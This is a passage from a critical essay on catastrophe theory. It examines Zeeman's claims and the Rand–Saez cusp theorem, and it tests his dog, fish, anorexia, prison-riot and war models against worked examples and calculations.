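In his *Scientific American* article, Zeeman made two claims that go beyond the theorem. The first is that catastrophe theory lets one "deduce the shape of the entire surface" from the fact that behaviour is bimodal for some settings of the controls. A simple counterexample shows that this is false. Let the equilibria be the solutions of

x³ − 3x = a

whatever the value of b. These are the equilibria of the standard cusp at b = 3, with two stable states for every a between −2 and 2, but here they stay where they are as b goes from −100 to 100. The behaviour surface is like a sheet of corrugated iron, with the same S-shaped cross-section all along its length. It has two parallel lines of folds and no cusp.

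This surface comes from a smooth potential with two controls, V = x⁴/4 − 3x²/2 − ax. It is typical, because a small change to V only bends the two lines of folds a little. Thom's theorem applies to it and correctly identifies its only singular points as folds. The surface shows all of Zeeman's five signs except divergence. A surface of this kind arises whenever the second factor has no effect on the behaviour, and it is easy to choose such a factor by mistake when modelling a quarrel or a war.

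One can reply that Zeeman usually had more than bimodality to go on. In his examples, behaviour was bimodal in one region of the control plane and had a single mode elsewhere. Even so, there need not be a cusp. Consider the system

dx/dt = −x[(x − 5)² + a² + (b − 3)² − 1]

This system always has a stable state at x = 0. When the controls are inside the circle of radius 1 around a = 0, b = 3, it has two more equilibria, at 5 ± √(1 − a² − (b − 3)²), the upper one stable and the lower one unstable. Behaviour is bimodal inside the circle and unimodal outside it, but every point on the circle is a fold, so there is no cusp. A system resting at 0 stays there however the controls change, while one resting near 6 drops to 0 when the controls leave the circle, so the jump goes only one way. A researcher who recorded only the number of modes at each setting would not notice the difference from a cusp.

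Zeeman's second claim is that whenever a continuously changing force has an abrupt effect, the process "must be described by a catastrophe". If "catastrophe" only means an abrupt change, as in Thom's original usage, the claim is true by definition. But Zeeman presented it as a consequence of the theorem, and read that way it is false. The thermostat described earlier jumps without a smooth potential. A system that follows Maxwell's convention is another exception, because it jumps from one minimum to another while both still exist and no equilibria merge. Harré, Harris and McCallum (2019), in *Singularities and Catastrophes in Economics*, quote Vladimir Arnold on the same effect in optimization, where the best choice can switch suddenly from one maximum to a competing one as a function changes smoothly. The theorem describes how individual maxima and minima appear and vanish, rather than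 switches between them.

Oscillating systems provide a third exception. Suppose that a system circles a rest state at a steady speed, and that its distance r from that state obeys

dr/dt = cr + 2r³ − r⁵

While the control c is negative, the rest state is stable. When c rises past zero, the rest state becomes unstable, and the slightest push sends the system out to a cycle of radius √2, or about 1.41. If c then falls, the cycle shrinks gradually until c reaches −1, where its radius is 1. Below that value the cycle vanishes, and the system drops back to rest. The smoothly changing control thus causes a sudden jump with hysteresis, but the seven forms do not include the jump from rest to cycle. Zeeman knew about such cases. Earlier in the article he mentioned the brain's alpha rhythm as a likely cyclic attractor and conceded that nobody yet knew the rules for jumps between cycles, but he ignored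 his own qualification when he wrote "must".

### How little the theorem rules out

Sussmann and Zahler also argued that the theorem tells an applied scientist almost nothing. In a preliminary study of 1976, Sussmann called his view of science Popperian, meaning that he expected a scientific theory to rule out some possible observations. It is hard to name any that the classification theorem rules out for a quarrel or a stock market. Researchers have a finite number of measurements, each with some error, and smooth surfaces both with and without a cusp will fit them. If the data seem to show a form that is not on the theorem's list, a defender can say that the family is not quite typical, that a fifth factor was at work, or that the measurements were too far from the singular point. The theorem then adds nothing to the observation that behaviour has two modes and jumps between them.

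This argument is strong when someone has inferred the potential from the jumps. It does not work when the potential has independent grounds, as in optics, where it is the travel time of light. The theorem then rules out specific observations. Thom used it to show that stationary caustics have only three kinds of singular point, so a photograph of a fourth kind that was stable under small movements of the apparatus would contradict that prediction.

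Stephen Smale had already shown in 1966 that structural stability is not typical of dynamical systems in general, as it is of potentials. When there are enough variables, some systems are not structurally stable, and no small change makes them so. A modeller who gives up the potential therefore cannot assume structural stability. In *Book Review*, his review of Zeeman's selected papers, Smale (1978) also attacked the step from local to global. According to Rand and Saez (2023), in *Bistable boundary conditions implying cusps*, a key point of his argument concerned when jumps seen at the edge of the control plane imply a cusp somewhere inside it.

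John Guckenheimer, who reviewed Thom's book in 1973, pointed out another gap. The theorem classifies functions, but a modeller wants to know how the system moves. This matters once there are two or more behaviour variables, because the order of peaks and valleys no longer determines where the system goes from each starting point, as it does along a line. The direction of steepest descent depends on how distance is measured, which a smooth change of coordinates alters. Two potentials can therefore have matching valleys, peaks and passes, yet the paths down from the same pass may lead to different valleys. As the controls change, such a path can switch valleys without any equilibrium appearing or vanishing. A system that has just lost its attractor may then end up somewhere quite different, even though the list of catastrophes is the same.

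### When a cusp has to be there

The critics had shown that bimodality alone does not imply a cusp. Tim Poston, a mathematician who had just written a textbook on catastrophe theory with Ian Stewart, replied to them in *On deducing the presence of catastrophes* (1978), where he asked whether bimodality and some reasonable extra information would together imply one. According to Rand and Saez, he thought the right information about the boundary of a region in the control plane would be enough. If the equilibria along one stretch of the boundary form an S-shaped curve with two folds, and there is a single equilibrium along the rest, then under reasonable conditions the region must contain a cusp.

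Poston was right about what to look for, but he had no published proof. He referred to a paper by Zeeman, "A boundary value problem involving cusps", which his reference list describes as "to appear". Rand and Saez could find no record of it. Zeeman had told one of them that he had heard of a proof by somebody else, and they found no record of that either. Zahler and Sussmann, meanwhile, had claimed in *Nature* in 1977 that the inference fails under any reasonable dynamical hypotheses. Stewart dealt with the case of one behaviour variable and a gradient system in 1980. The general question then stayed open until 2023, when Rand and Saez proved that a cusp follows under these hypotheses:

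- There are two controls, and they range over a region without holes.
- The system has any finite number of behaviour variables. Its states fill a region shaped like a ball, and at the edge of that region all motion is inward.
- The system is "gradient-like", which means that equilibria are its only form of recurrent behaviour, so that it has no cycles.
- Above one stretch of the boundary of the control region lies a smooth curve of equilibria with exactly two folds. They divide it into two stretches of attractors and, between them, a stretch of saddles, which are equilibria unstable in one direction only.
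- The two folds are "opposed": the saddle meets one attractor from one side and the other attractor from the opposite side.
- There are no other bifurcation points anywhere on the boundary.
- The family is typical.

These hypotheses imply that the region contains an odd number of cusps, and therefore at least one. There may also be other equilibria, and other kinds of bifurcation may occur inside the region.

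With one behaviour variable, the proof takes only a few lines. Write the system as dx/dt = f. At a fold, both f and its first derivative with respect to x are zero, and the sign of the second derivative gives the direction in which the system moves once the attractor has gone. A line of folds enters the region at the first fold on the boundary and must leave at the second, which is the only exit. The two folds are opposed, so the second derivative is positive at one end of the line and negative at the other. It must be zero somewhere in between, and in a typical family that point is a cusp. Each further cusp reverses the sign, so the number of cusps is odd. In the standard cusp, the second derivative is −6x. When b = 3, it is 6 at the fold at x = −1 and −6 at the fold at x = 1, and it is zero at the tip, where b = 0.

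With more variables, the direction of escape can turn as one follows the line of folds, and it might come back reversed, as a direction does on a Möbius strip. Rand and Saez spend most of their proof ruling that out. A revised version from December 2024 also covers a more general class of systems, but for these it shows only that the region contains either an odd number of cusps or a fold-Hopf point, where a fold coincides with the onset of oscillation. Gradient systems, which have a potential, cannot begin to oscillate, so for them the boundary conditions still force a cusp.

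The hypotheses also account for the earlier counterexamples. Let a and b both run from −3 to 3. For the standard cusp, the boundary of this square has only two folds, at a = −2 and a = 2 on the side where b = 3, and the tip lies inside. The corrugated surface has two more folds on the side where b = −3, so each line of folds runs straight across without meeting the other. The system with the circle also has only two folds on the boundary, at a = −1 and a = 1, but its equilibria there form a separate arch above the state at zero instead of an S. The second derivative is −10 at both folds, so it does not have to change sign between them. An experimenter could tell the arch from an S by moving a back and forth along that side, because a system on an S-shaped curve jumps in both directions.

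Zahler and Sussmann were therefore wrong that no reasonable hypotheses would do. Zeeman's claim about bimodality remains false, because a researcher has to know what happens all the way round the boundary, and has to have grounds for assuming a smooth, typical family without cycles. The result does not give the shape of the entire surface either. The potential

V = x⁶/6 − x⁴/4 − bx²/2 − ax

is a slice of the butterfly. On a large enough rectangle, it has the same pattern on the boundary as the standard cusp: two opposed folds on one side and a single equilibrium on the others. Inside are three cusps, at a = b = 0 and at a ≈ ±0.13, b ≈ −0.45. At a = 0 and b = −0.2, the system has stable states near −0.85 and 0.85, and a third at exactly zero, in the middle that the standard cusp makes inaccessible.

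## Zeeman's model of the angry and frightened dog

Zeeman opened his *Scientific American* article with a dog that is both angry and afraid. He based the model on two facial signs and some common knowledge about dogs. He had an energy function for the cardboard disk but not for the dog, and he had no measurements from around the edge of the control plane.

### Reading a dog's face

The facial signs came from the Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz, a founder of the study of animal behaviour. Lorenz held that two conflicting drives, rage and fear, influence aggression, and that an observer can read both from a dog's face. Rage shows in how wide the mouth opens or how much the teeth show, and fear in how flat the ears lie. Zeeman made rage and fear the two control factors. His behaviour variable runs from retreat through cowering, avoidance, neutrality, growling and snarling to attack.

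He then considered how likely each behaviour is. A calm dog will probably do something neutral, an angry one will attack and a frightened one will flee. Zeeman wrote that when a dog is both very angry and very frightened, indifference is the least likely response, so rage and fear do not simply cancel out. The likelihood curve he drew for such a dog has one peak at attack, another at flight and a trough in between. The peaks for all combinations of rage and fear form the top and bottom sheets of the cusp surface, and the troughs form the middle sheet.

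In the model, an angry dog that becomes steadily more afraid keeps attacking until it reaches the edge of the surface's top sheet, then suddenly flees. Zeeman called this a flight catastrophe. In an attack catastrophe, a frightened dog that becomes steadily angrier suddenly attacks. If rage and fear rise together from zero, a tiny difference between them decides whether the dog attacks or flees. The dog's recent moods also matter, and Zeeman remarked that nobody should be surprised that frightening an angry dog has a different effect from angering a frightened one.

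In Zeeman's model, bared teeth are a measure of rage, but snarling, which bares the teeth, counts as behaviour. Some of the match between rage and behaviour would therefore appear whatever went on inside the dog. A researcher could avoid this by controlling the provocation and the threat directly and recording only whether the dog moved forwards or back.

Animals in conflict also behave in ways that Zeeman's axis leaves out. The Dutch ethologist Niko Tinbergen watched male sticklebacks at the border between two territories, where the urges to attack and to flee are about equal. The fish often stood on their heads and dug in the sand, as they do when building a nest. Digging is neither attack nor flight, and it occurs just where the cusp has its inaccessible middle. A defender of the model could add a third stable state or a second behaviour variable, but the model would then need more than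 two causes and one axis.

### What compels the dog

Zeeman called the model phenomenological, meaning it described a pattern without deriving it from a mechanism. He granted that it only restated, at a more abstract level, the question of why the dog acts as it does. He wanted to know what keeps the dog on the surface, and why it jumps at the edge instead of passing smoothly from one sheet to the other.

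The disk's jumps come from the energy in the rubber bands and the friction that drains it. A likelihood curve cannot explain the dog's jumps in the same way. Suppose that a dog with equal rage and fear chooses at random, with even odds, whether to attack or flee at every encounter. Its likelihood curve has two peaks, but its behavior shows no hysteresis because each choice is independent of the last. To get the predicted jumps from the curve, Zeeman had to assume that something keeps the dog doing what it is already doing.

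Zeeman added attractors in the brain to his model, reasoning that neurons form large interconnected networks, that such networks are dynamical systems, and that attractors can represent the equilibrium states of any dynamical system. When the current attractor loses its stability, the brain moves quickly to another. He expected the model to work best for older regions such as the midbrain, whose dense connections might make them act as a unit. He thought activity in the cerebral cortex was much more complex.

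This is a reasonable hypothesis, but nobody had measured the attractors. Zeeman inferred them from the stability of moods and then used them to explain that stability, which is circular. Avoiding this would require evidence of the attractors that is independent of the behaviour they were meant to explain, such as recordings of the same brain activity returning after a disturbance.

The attractor also differs from a purpose in the ordinary sense. People say that a dog runs away to reach safety, and they expect it to try another way out if someone shuts the gate. In Zeeman's model the dog settles into fleeing, whether or not it reaches safety. Safety is not a value of the behaviour variable, and the equation does not represent the gate. The attractor explains at most why the dog persists in a kind of action, not why it changes its route when the action fails.

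### A dog that never flees

The classification theorem does not specify how rage and fear relate to the standard controls a and b. For water, van der Waals' equation specifies how temperature and pressure relate to them. The Santa Fe Institute's *Transitions in complex systems*, a textbook chapter on catastrophe models in psychology, gives this as the advantage of a mechanistic model over a phenomenological one, since the researcher can work out from it how measurable quantities enter the cusp. Zeeman had no such equation for dogs, and a small calculation shows how much this matters.

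Let R be rage and F be fear, on some scale, and let

a = k(R − F)

b = R + F − 3

Positive x means attack and negative x means flight. The number k sets how strongly the difference between rage and fear pushes the dog toward attack or flight. If rage stays at 3 while fear, F, rises from 0, then a = k(3 − F) and b = F. The dog starts on the attack sheet and, by the usual rule, stays in its valley until the valley disappears.

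| Fear F | x when k = 2 | x when k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 1.77 | 1.62 |
| 4 | 1.68 | 1.86 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 2.00 |
| 5.45 | jumps from 1.35 to −2.69 | 2.06 |
| 6 | −2.85 | 2.15 |
| 9 | −3.52 | 2.58 |

With k = 2 the dog behaves as Zeeman described, and flees when fear reaches about 5.45. With k = 1 it never flees, however frightened it gets. It even becomes more aggressive, since fear drives the two stable states apart faster than it pushes the dog towards flight. Putting a and b into the formula for the bifurcation set shows that flight requires

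27k²(F − 3)² = 4F³

for some F above 3. The smallest k for which this has a solution is √3, or about 1.73, and the dog then flees at F = 9. Both dogs have a cusp with its tip at R = F = 1.5, and both satisfy Thom's theorem. Zeeman wrote that an enraged dog will "eventually" retreat if its fear keeps growing, but the cusp alone does not imply this. It also depends on k, which he had no way of knowing.

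The units are just as arbitrary. R − F is meaningful only if one unit of rage balances one unit of fear, and nobody knows how many degrees of ear-flattening balance a centimetre of open mouth. For the model to make definite predictions, a researcher would have to estimate this conversion rate, k and the constant 3 from some dogs, then test the result on others. Statisticians later developed methods for fitting cusps to data. A testable prediction of the symmetrical version above is that a dog held at fear 3 while its rage rises should attack when its rage reaches 5.45, the level of fear at which the angry dog fled.

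The result also depends on the rule for jumping. When k = 2 and F = 5, the dog is still attacking, although its valley is only about 0.11 deep and the bottom of the flight valley is about 17.5 lower. If the valleys correspond to peaks of likelihood, as Zeeman proposed, flight is by far the likeliest behaviour at that point, but his dog stays at its local peak. If it always went to the highest peak, which is Maxwell's convention, it would flee as soon as F passed 3, whatever the value of k, and the hysteresis would vanish. According to the Santa Fe Institute chapter, a lot of random disturbance has much the same effect, so demonstrating hysteresis takes precise experimental control. With enough disturbance, a dog with k = 1 might flee when it otherwise would not.

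The brain-attractor hypothesis has one consequence that an experimenter could look for in the dog's behavior. After a small push, x returns to its stable value at a rate of 3x² − b. For the dog with k = 2, this rate falls from 9.9 at F = 0 to 6 at F = 3 and 2.3 at F = 5, and reaches zero at the jump. A dog close to fleeing should therefore take longer than usual to resume its attack after a brief distraction. A dog that switched at a fixed threshold would not necessarily slow down.

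Zeeman used the same surface for people. In a quarrel, anger and fear push the opponents out of rational discussion, first into assertion or concession and finally into fury or tears. He concluded that it is best to state one's case and leave, so that emotions can subside. For self-pity, the controls are frustration and anxiety. Zeeman wrote that sympathy often fails to help, whereas a sarcastic remark raises frustration until the person jumps from self-pity to anger, which releases tension and allows a return to calm. He thought the model explained this irony. But the arithmetic above still applies with frustration in place of rage and anxiety in place of fear, so sarcasm never works in the model if k is 1.

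### Fish with two perimeters

The most testable of the animal models concerns tropical fish that keep permanent nests on coral reefs. The control variables are the size of an invading fish and the resident's closeness to its nest. A resident that meets a larger fish while foraging flees towards its nest, then turns and fights at a distance from the nest that Zeeman called the defence perimeter. A resident threatened at its nest chases the invader away and gives up at another distance, the attack perimeter. Zeeman predicted that the defence perimeter would be smaller than the attack perimeter.

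This is an example of hysteresis. Suppose for simplicity that b stays at 3 and a = 4 − r, where r is the distance from the nest in metres. A chasing fish stays on the attack sheet until a falls to −2, at r = 6. A fleeing fish stays on the flight sheet until a rises to 2, at r = 2. For a larger invader, a might be 3 − r, and both perimeters would shrink by one metre, to 5 and 1. Zeeman likewise expected that a bigger intruder could get closer to the nest before the resident fights.

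Zeeman pointed out that in mated pairs, the partner closer to the nest defends it more vigorously, and said that the model readily accounts for this. Any model in which closeness to the nest makes a fish bolder would also account for it. The two perimeters are better evidence, though a fish following a simple rule with two switching distances, like the thermostat's two temperatures, would also have them. A cusp more specifically implies that the gap between the perimeters should narrow as the invader gets smaller, and that below a certain size the resident should change gradually from fighting to fleeing.

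An experimenter would need to control the invader's movements, because the resident faces a pursuing opponent in one of Zeeman's scenes and a fleeing one in the other. A fish may well chase a fleeing rival further than it would confront an advancing one, so the perimeters could differ without any hysteresis. Tinbergen had already shown how to deal with this kind of problem by putting two male sticklebacks in glass tubes and moving them between their territories. Whichever fish was at home tried to attack, and the other tried to flee. Moving a tube slowly out from the nest and back again, with fish of several sizes, would have given both perimeters.

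### Anorexia and the trance

Zeeman developed his most ambitious behavioural model, of anorexia nervosa, with J. Hevesi, a British psychotherapist who treated patients with trances. According to the article, the illness starts with obsessive fasting, and after about two years a second phase usually follows in which the patient alternates between fasting and gorging. (Psychiatrists now recognise bulimia nervosa as a separate disorder.) The switching between fasting and gorging, without normal eating in between, suggested a cusp. Recovery suggested a third stable state, so Zeeman used the butterfly catastrophe, which has four controls.

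- Hunger is the normal factor. In a healthy person it produces a smooth cycle between eating and satiety.
- The splitting factor is how abnormal the patient's attitudes to food have become.
- Loss of self-control, measured by loss of weight, is what Zeeman called the bias factor. It swings the cusp to one side.
- Reassurance is the butterfly factor, which creates the third state.

At first the whole hunger cycle lies on the fasting sheet, so the patient stays in a fasting frame of mind even while eating her small meals. As she loses weight, the cusp swings until its edge crosses the cycle. Hunger then makes her jump from fasting to gorging, and exhaustion and disgust eventually make her jump back. Patients called the first jump "letting go" and the second the "knockout". Zeeman interpreted the trance as a state between fasting and gorging, in which the patient is free of thoughts about food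 and the therapist can reassure her. After about two weeks, usually around the seventh session, her abnormal attitudes collapse. She may speak of a "moment of rebirth", and finds that she can eat without fear of gorging.

As evidence, Zeeman reported that in a recent survey of 1,000 anorexic patients, only Hevesi's said that they were completely cured. He did not say how many of Hevesi's patients were in the survey, how they came to be in it, or how long they stayed well. He also did not describe a comparison with similar patients who did not receive the therapy. People who go through an intense treatment and feel reborn may be more willing than others to call themselves cured. Even if the therapy worked, that would not show that the model was right, because reassurance might help a frightened patient whether or not a butterfly catastrophe described her brain. The geometry also does not imply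 that the fourth factor should be reassurance or that recovery should take seven sessions.

Zeeman thought the model was stronger because it made sense of how patients described themselves. Some of their descriptions fit the surface well, but he built the surface around a cycle of letting go and knockout, so the fit is weak support for the model. He admitted that leaving out a further control, drowsiness, which governs falling asleep and waking, made the path he drew from trance to normal eating misleading. Adding drowsiness gives the model five controls, so Thom's list of seven forms no longer covers it.

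### Objections, replies and missing experiments

*A critique of applied catastrophe theory in the behavioral sciences* (Sussmann and Zahler, 1978) argues mainly from Zeeman's model of war, but its complaint that the catastrophes only restate the fact that discontinuities exist closely fits his dog model too. Zeeman first observed that an angry, frightened dog either attacks or flees, then drew a surface with two sheets and concluded that the dog would switch abruptly between attacking and fleeing.

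The objection is weaker against hysteresis. The model predicts that the dog will flee at one level of fear and resume its attack at another, which does not follow from two peaks of likelihood and could turn out to be false. Most people could guess without a model that an angry dog keeps attacking for a while as it becomes frightened, but they could not guess the two thresholds or how these change with rage, and Zeeman could not calculate them.

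In 1977, the physicist Michael Berry and others replied with letters in *Nature* defending catastrophe theory. Poston wrote that the letters had exposed many errors and misquotations in an earlier article by Zahler and Sussmann, and that Zahler's answer, *Catastrophe theory reply* (1978), had added some new ones. Such errors would make the critics less reliable, but correcting them would not provide a way to measure a dog's fear.

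Poston's mathematical reply is more useful here, because his condition on the boundary suggests an experiment. Suppose k = 2 and rage and fear can each go up to 6. The experimenter makes the dog as angry as possible, then as frightened as possible, and then lets its anger subside. The dog should attack until rage falls to about 3.1, and then flee. The experimenter then reverses the path, raising rage to 6 before letting fear subside. The dog should keep fleeing until fear falls to about 3.1. If its behaviour changes smoothly along the rest of the boundary, and the other conditions in Rand and Saez's proof hold, there must be a cusp inside the boundary. The experimenter would not need to know k in advance, but might not be able to control the dog's rage and fear in this way.

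In 1976 Zeeman reported no experiment of this kind on dogs and no measurements of the perimeters of fish. The confirmations he cited were about embryos and the optics of caustics. The dog still became a textbook example. In *An Introduction to Catastrophe Theory*, Saunders (1980) sketched the surface to see what it suggested about the animal and wrote that "we also discover" sudden jumps and hysteresis, which were both properties of the surface he had just drawn.

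## Prison disturbances and decisions for war

For his model of prison disturbances, Zeeman had records from Gartree, a high-security prison in Leicestershire, whereas he had no measurements for his dog model. He wrote the prison model with C. S. Hall, the Warwick statistician P. J. Harrison and two prison psychologists, Hugh Marriage and Peter Shapland. In their cusp, tension and alienation are the control factors and disorder is the behaviour variable. In 1976 Zeeman and the Brazilian mathematician Carlos Isnard published a model of war with the same geometry, but they argued for it from assumptions about public opinion.

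### A bomb with a detonator

Shapland's interest in riots predated the cusp. In the second half of 1972, disturbances broke out in a number of English prisons, many of them sit-downs. Shapland, the regional psychologist for the Midlands, wrote about their causes in the Prison Service Journal (1973). He noticed that the conditions people blame for riots exist in many prisons, yet disturbances are relatively rare. Borrowing an image from the criminologist Vernon Fox, he compared a prison to a bomb, which needs a strong perimeter and pressure inside. The pressure depends on the kind of prisoners the prison holds and how the staff control them. Shapland thought that, because this control ultimately rests on force, prisoners become more alienated as the staff use more coercion.

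A disturbance also needs a trigger, and Shapland thought the most common and most serious was something that prisoners see as an injustice. At Dartmoor in 1932, for example, prisoners resented the governor's punishments and were angry that they now had to spend twelve months in a work party, instead of three, before they could change jobs.

In a cusp model of this, tension is the natural choice for the normal factor and alienation for the splitting factor. When alienation is low, disorder grows gradually with tension. When it is high, a prison can have two stable states, quiet and riot. A quiet prison then stays quiet as tension rises, until the quiet state disappears and the prison jumps to riot.

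The equation also gives the size of incident needed to start a riot. In the standard cusp with b = 3, the incident must push the state from the quiet valley over the peak, a distance of 1.73 when a = 0, 1.18 when a = 1 and 0.37 when a = 1.9. At a = 2, a riot starts without any incident. A broken window that caused no trouble in March could therefore start a riot in June. This answers Shapland's puzzle better than a list of causes does, because it explains why the causes can be present for a long time without a riot.

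The geometry also implies that a more alienated prison stays quiet for longer as tension rises, and then has a worse riot. When b is 1, the quiet state disappears at a = 0.38 and disorder jumps by 1.73 units. When b is 3, it disappears only at a = 2, and the jump is 3 units. If the model is right, staff should worry more about a silent, alienated prison than about one where prisoners grumble, and they should work on alienation first. Comparing prisons could test this prediction, so the model could be shown to be wrong in a way that Thom's account of the hunting predator could not.

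The cusp model would not cover every disturbance. Shapland distinguished riots, which are unplanned and start from a single event, from demonstrations such as strikes and sit-downs, which prisoners plan. A planned sit-down takes a prison suddenly from order to disorder, but it starts on the day its organisers choose, whether or not any valley in the model has disappeared. Prisoners also copy each other. Shapland listed events in other prisons, and the activities of the prisoners' organisation PROP, among the things that can set off a disturbance. A model of one prison with two controls leaves out both planning and these outside influences, so a sudden outbreak in the records is not enough to show a cusp.

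### Reading tension from the files

Tension in a prison cannot be measured directly. In 1973 Shapland had no research to go on, but he suggested that prisons might already have the "pressure gauges" they needed in their own files, such as disciplinary reports, petitions and applications, sickness rates and acts of sabotage. He offered this list as ideas to try out, two years before the model appeared, and it is useful mainly because it shows how hard it is to choose measures.

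A prisoner who petitions is unhappy, but he still expects somebody to read what he writes. If prisoners give up on the authorities altogether, petitions may fall as alienation rises. Disciplinary reports count what officers write down, so they rise when prisoners behave worse but also when a strict officer comes on duty. At Dartmoor punishment was itself a grievance, so the reports could measure a cause of trouble as well as a symptom. Sabotage is already a form of disorder, so using it to measure tension would build in part of the match between tension and disorder, much as bared teeth did for the dog. Sickness may rise because of influenza. In the same issue of the Prison Service Journal, R. S. Taylor suggested that "going sick" can express aggression, but he was writing about the officers.

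After a riot, staff usually punish the participants and separate them from other prisoners, so any measure based on punishment or segregation will be high in the following weeks, whatever caused the riot. Only records from the weeks before a riot can count as a warning.

A defender of the method could reply that a measure of tension can be useful even if it also reflects other things. Sailors used barometers to predict storms long before anyone had a good theory of storms. If some mixture of sick reports and petitions rises before each outbreak and stays low otherwise, a prison governor can use it without knowing what tension is. I think this is right, but only if the researchers settle on the mixture before they look at the dates of the riots.

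In earlier research, Marriage took 11 variables from the prison index, including the size of each prison and the prisoners' ages and previous convictions, and asked which best predicted the extent of the disturbances in late 1972. The best combination was youth and a high average sentence, counting past sentences as well as the present one. But 11 variables make 55 pairs, and the best of 55 will look fairly good even if none of them has much to do with riots. Shapland, who reported the result, called it tentative and said somebody needed to repeat the study.

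If the result holds up, it provides a baseline for judging the cusp model. Marriage's two variables are simple facts about the prisoners, and combining them requires no potential or bifurcation set. They can identify which prisons are at risk, but not in which week, because prisoners' ages and sentences change slowly. Weekly records from a single prison could show when the risk is high. Even then, a fair test would compare the cusp with a simple rule that uses the same records, such as "expect trouble when tension passes 40".

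### Where to put the cusp

Once the measures are fixed, somebody still has to place the cusp on them. Suppose that tension, T, is exactly the normal factor and alienation, A, exactly the splitting factor. Placing the cusp then takes three numbers: the tip's position on each axis, T₀ and A₀, and a width, c. Riots begin on the edge

T = T₀ + c(A − A₀)^(3/2)

and order returns on the other edge, where the plus sign becomes a minus. Now take two invented riots, one starting at alienation 50 and tension 40, the other at alienation 65 and tension 46. Both of the following cusps fit them exactly.

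| | Narrow cusp | Wide cusp |
|---|---|---|
| Alienation at the tip | 49 | 1 |
| Tension at the tip | 39.9 | 27.8 |
| Riot begins, at alienation 50 | 40 | 40 |
| Riot begins, at alienation 65 | 46 | 46 |
| Order returns, at alienation 65 | 33.8 | 9.6 |

The two cusps give the same account of the past but very different thresholds for calm. With the narrow one, staff can expect calm once tension falls to about 34, while with the wide one it has to fall to about 10. A third riot would usually be enough to choose between them, but it would also fix the last adjustable number, so the model would fit perfectly without having been tested. If tension and alienation can each affect both a and b, there are seven numbers to adjust: three for a, three for b and one for the zero of the disorder scale. Few prisons have enough riots in a year to determine seven numbers, let alone test them.

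Data on recoveries would help, since recoveries lie on the cusp's other edge, but prison riots seldom end because tension has gradually fallen. Staff retake the building or move the ringleaders to other prisons. In the model's terms, they force the prison out of the riot state while that state is still stable. This makes hysteresis, the most informative of the cusp's five signs, very hard to observe in a prison. A better plan would be to pool records from many prisons, fit the cusp to some of them, and test whether it predicts outbreaks in the rest.

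The prison service's Directorate of Psychological Services published *A model for prison disturbances* as a 20-page report in 1975. A five-page paper, *Prison disturbances* (1976), appeared in the proceedings of a conference in Seattle. A version for criminologists followed in the *British Journal of Criminology* in July 1977, according to the London Mathematical Society's *Sir Christopher Zeeman Archive*.

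The cusp model does not seem to have changed how governors talked about riots. In 1981 Philip Wheatley, an assistant governor who had served at Hull, listed the serious disorders since 1969, including riots at Gartree in 1974 and 1978. He complained that there had been little open critical analysis of how and why such things happen. His complaint suggests that few people were using the model as a warning system, so the 1978 riot at Gartree is not evidence against it.

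Later researchers on prison riots paid more attention to how prisons are run. At the state penitentiary in New Mexico, officials cut back jobs and recreation after 1975, violence among prisoners increased, and a riot broke out in 1980. The sociologists Useem and Goldstone compared two reforms of the 1990s. New Mexico privatised several prisons, which soon had multiple riots, while reforms at Rikers Island in New York ended many years of violence. They attributed both outcomes to the actions of administrators and governments. Two cases cannot establish a general theory, but researchers can find out when a prison was privatised, which they cannot do for a change in tension. Others have studied how riots affect prisoners. In *Chaos Before Peace*, Usman and Turanovic (2025) used regression discontinuity, a method that tests for a jump in the data by comparing cases just on either side of a cutoff.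 Unlike catastrophe theory, it does not require a potential function to explain the jump.

### Hawks, doves and a government that wants support

Isnard and Zeeman presented their war model in a long chapter of *The Use of Models in the Social Sciences* (1976). They hoped their examples might suggest to specialists how to use catastrophe theory in their own fields, and they aimed only for a qualitative account of the points where a small change in one variable can cause a large change in another.

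Zeeman explained the model to a wider public in *Scientific American*. He put a country's possible actions on a single line, from surrender and appeasement through neutrality to blockade and full-scale attack. Threat replaces the dog's rage and cost replaces its fear, so in the model a country that faces a serious threat at little cost wants to fight, and one that faces a high cost and little threat wants peace. When threat and cost are both high, opinion often splits into hawks, who favour attack, and doves, who favour surrender. The model also assumes that the government keeps adjusting its policy to increase its support.

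Zeeman drew several conclusions from this. A threatened nation may make one concession after another and then suddenly declare war. A nation at war may suddenly surrender when the costs pass some limit. Governments delay before doing either, which he took as a sign of hysteresis. Two equally strong nations with similar public opinion may also diverge, with one becoming more aggressive and the other more submissive.

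The war model is in one respect the best of Zeeman's behavioural models, because pollsters can measure support for different policies without waiting to see what the government does. For the dog, Zeeman had to guess at attractors in the brain. Support is the potential with its sign reversed, so one could measure it and then check whether the government moves towards greater support. Seeking support is also a purpose in the ordinary sense, and the modeller assumes it openly instead of reading it into the equation afterwards.

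### How long a government waits

The assumptions are easier to judge with a definite curve for public opinion. Suppose that the policies hawks prefer form a bell curve around the point m, and those doves prefer form one around −m, each with a standard deviation of 1. Let p be the share of hawks. The support for a policy x is the height of the combined curve at x. Setting the slope to zero gives the peaks and the trough between them:

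ln(p/(1 − p)) = ln((m + x)/(m − x)) − 2mx

If m is 1 or less, there is always a single peak. If m is more than 1, there are two peaks as long as the groups are not too unequal in size. Near m = 1 and x = 0, expanding the logarithm turns the equation into

x³ − 3m²(m² − 1)x ≈ (3m³/2) ln(p/(1 − p))

In this standard cusp, the balance between hawks and doves is the normal factor, and the distance between them is the splitting factor. Threat raises the share of hawks, cost lowers it, and the two together increase the distance between the groups.

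A government that makes only small changes, and only when they gain support, stays at its peak of support until that peak disappears. The exact equation shows how long that takes.

| Distance of each group from the centre (m) | A dovish government turns hawkish when hawks reach | A hawkish government turns dovish when hawks fall to |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | no jump | no jump |
| 1.2 | 59% | 41% |
| 1.5 | 81% | 19% |
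| 2.0 | 98.7% | 1.3% |

The last row is hard to believe. When the groups are far apart, a dovish government keeps following the doves until they make up only 1.3 per cent of the country, because every policy close to its own is even less popular. Real governments read polls and would notice the hawkish majority. A government that chose the most popular policy would switch when hawks reached 50 per cent, and there would be no hysteresis.

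So the delay before a war depends almost entirely on how far beyond its current policy the government can see. Zeeman describes a government that continuously adapts its policy, which suggests small steps, but the split between hawks and doves doesn't imply them. Governments certainly do delay, though they may have other reasons. A prime minister who has promised peace may be embarrassed to declare war, however many voters have come to want one.

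### A third peak

The cusp also makes negotiation impossible just when it seems most needed, because negotiation lies in the inaccessible middle. Yet governments do negotiate in the middle of wars. The United States withdrew its troops from Vietnam in stages between 1969 and 1973, while its diplomats held talks in Paris. To allow for compromise, Zeeman replaced the cusp with the butterfly, whose equilibria are the solutions of

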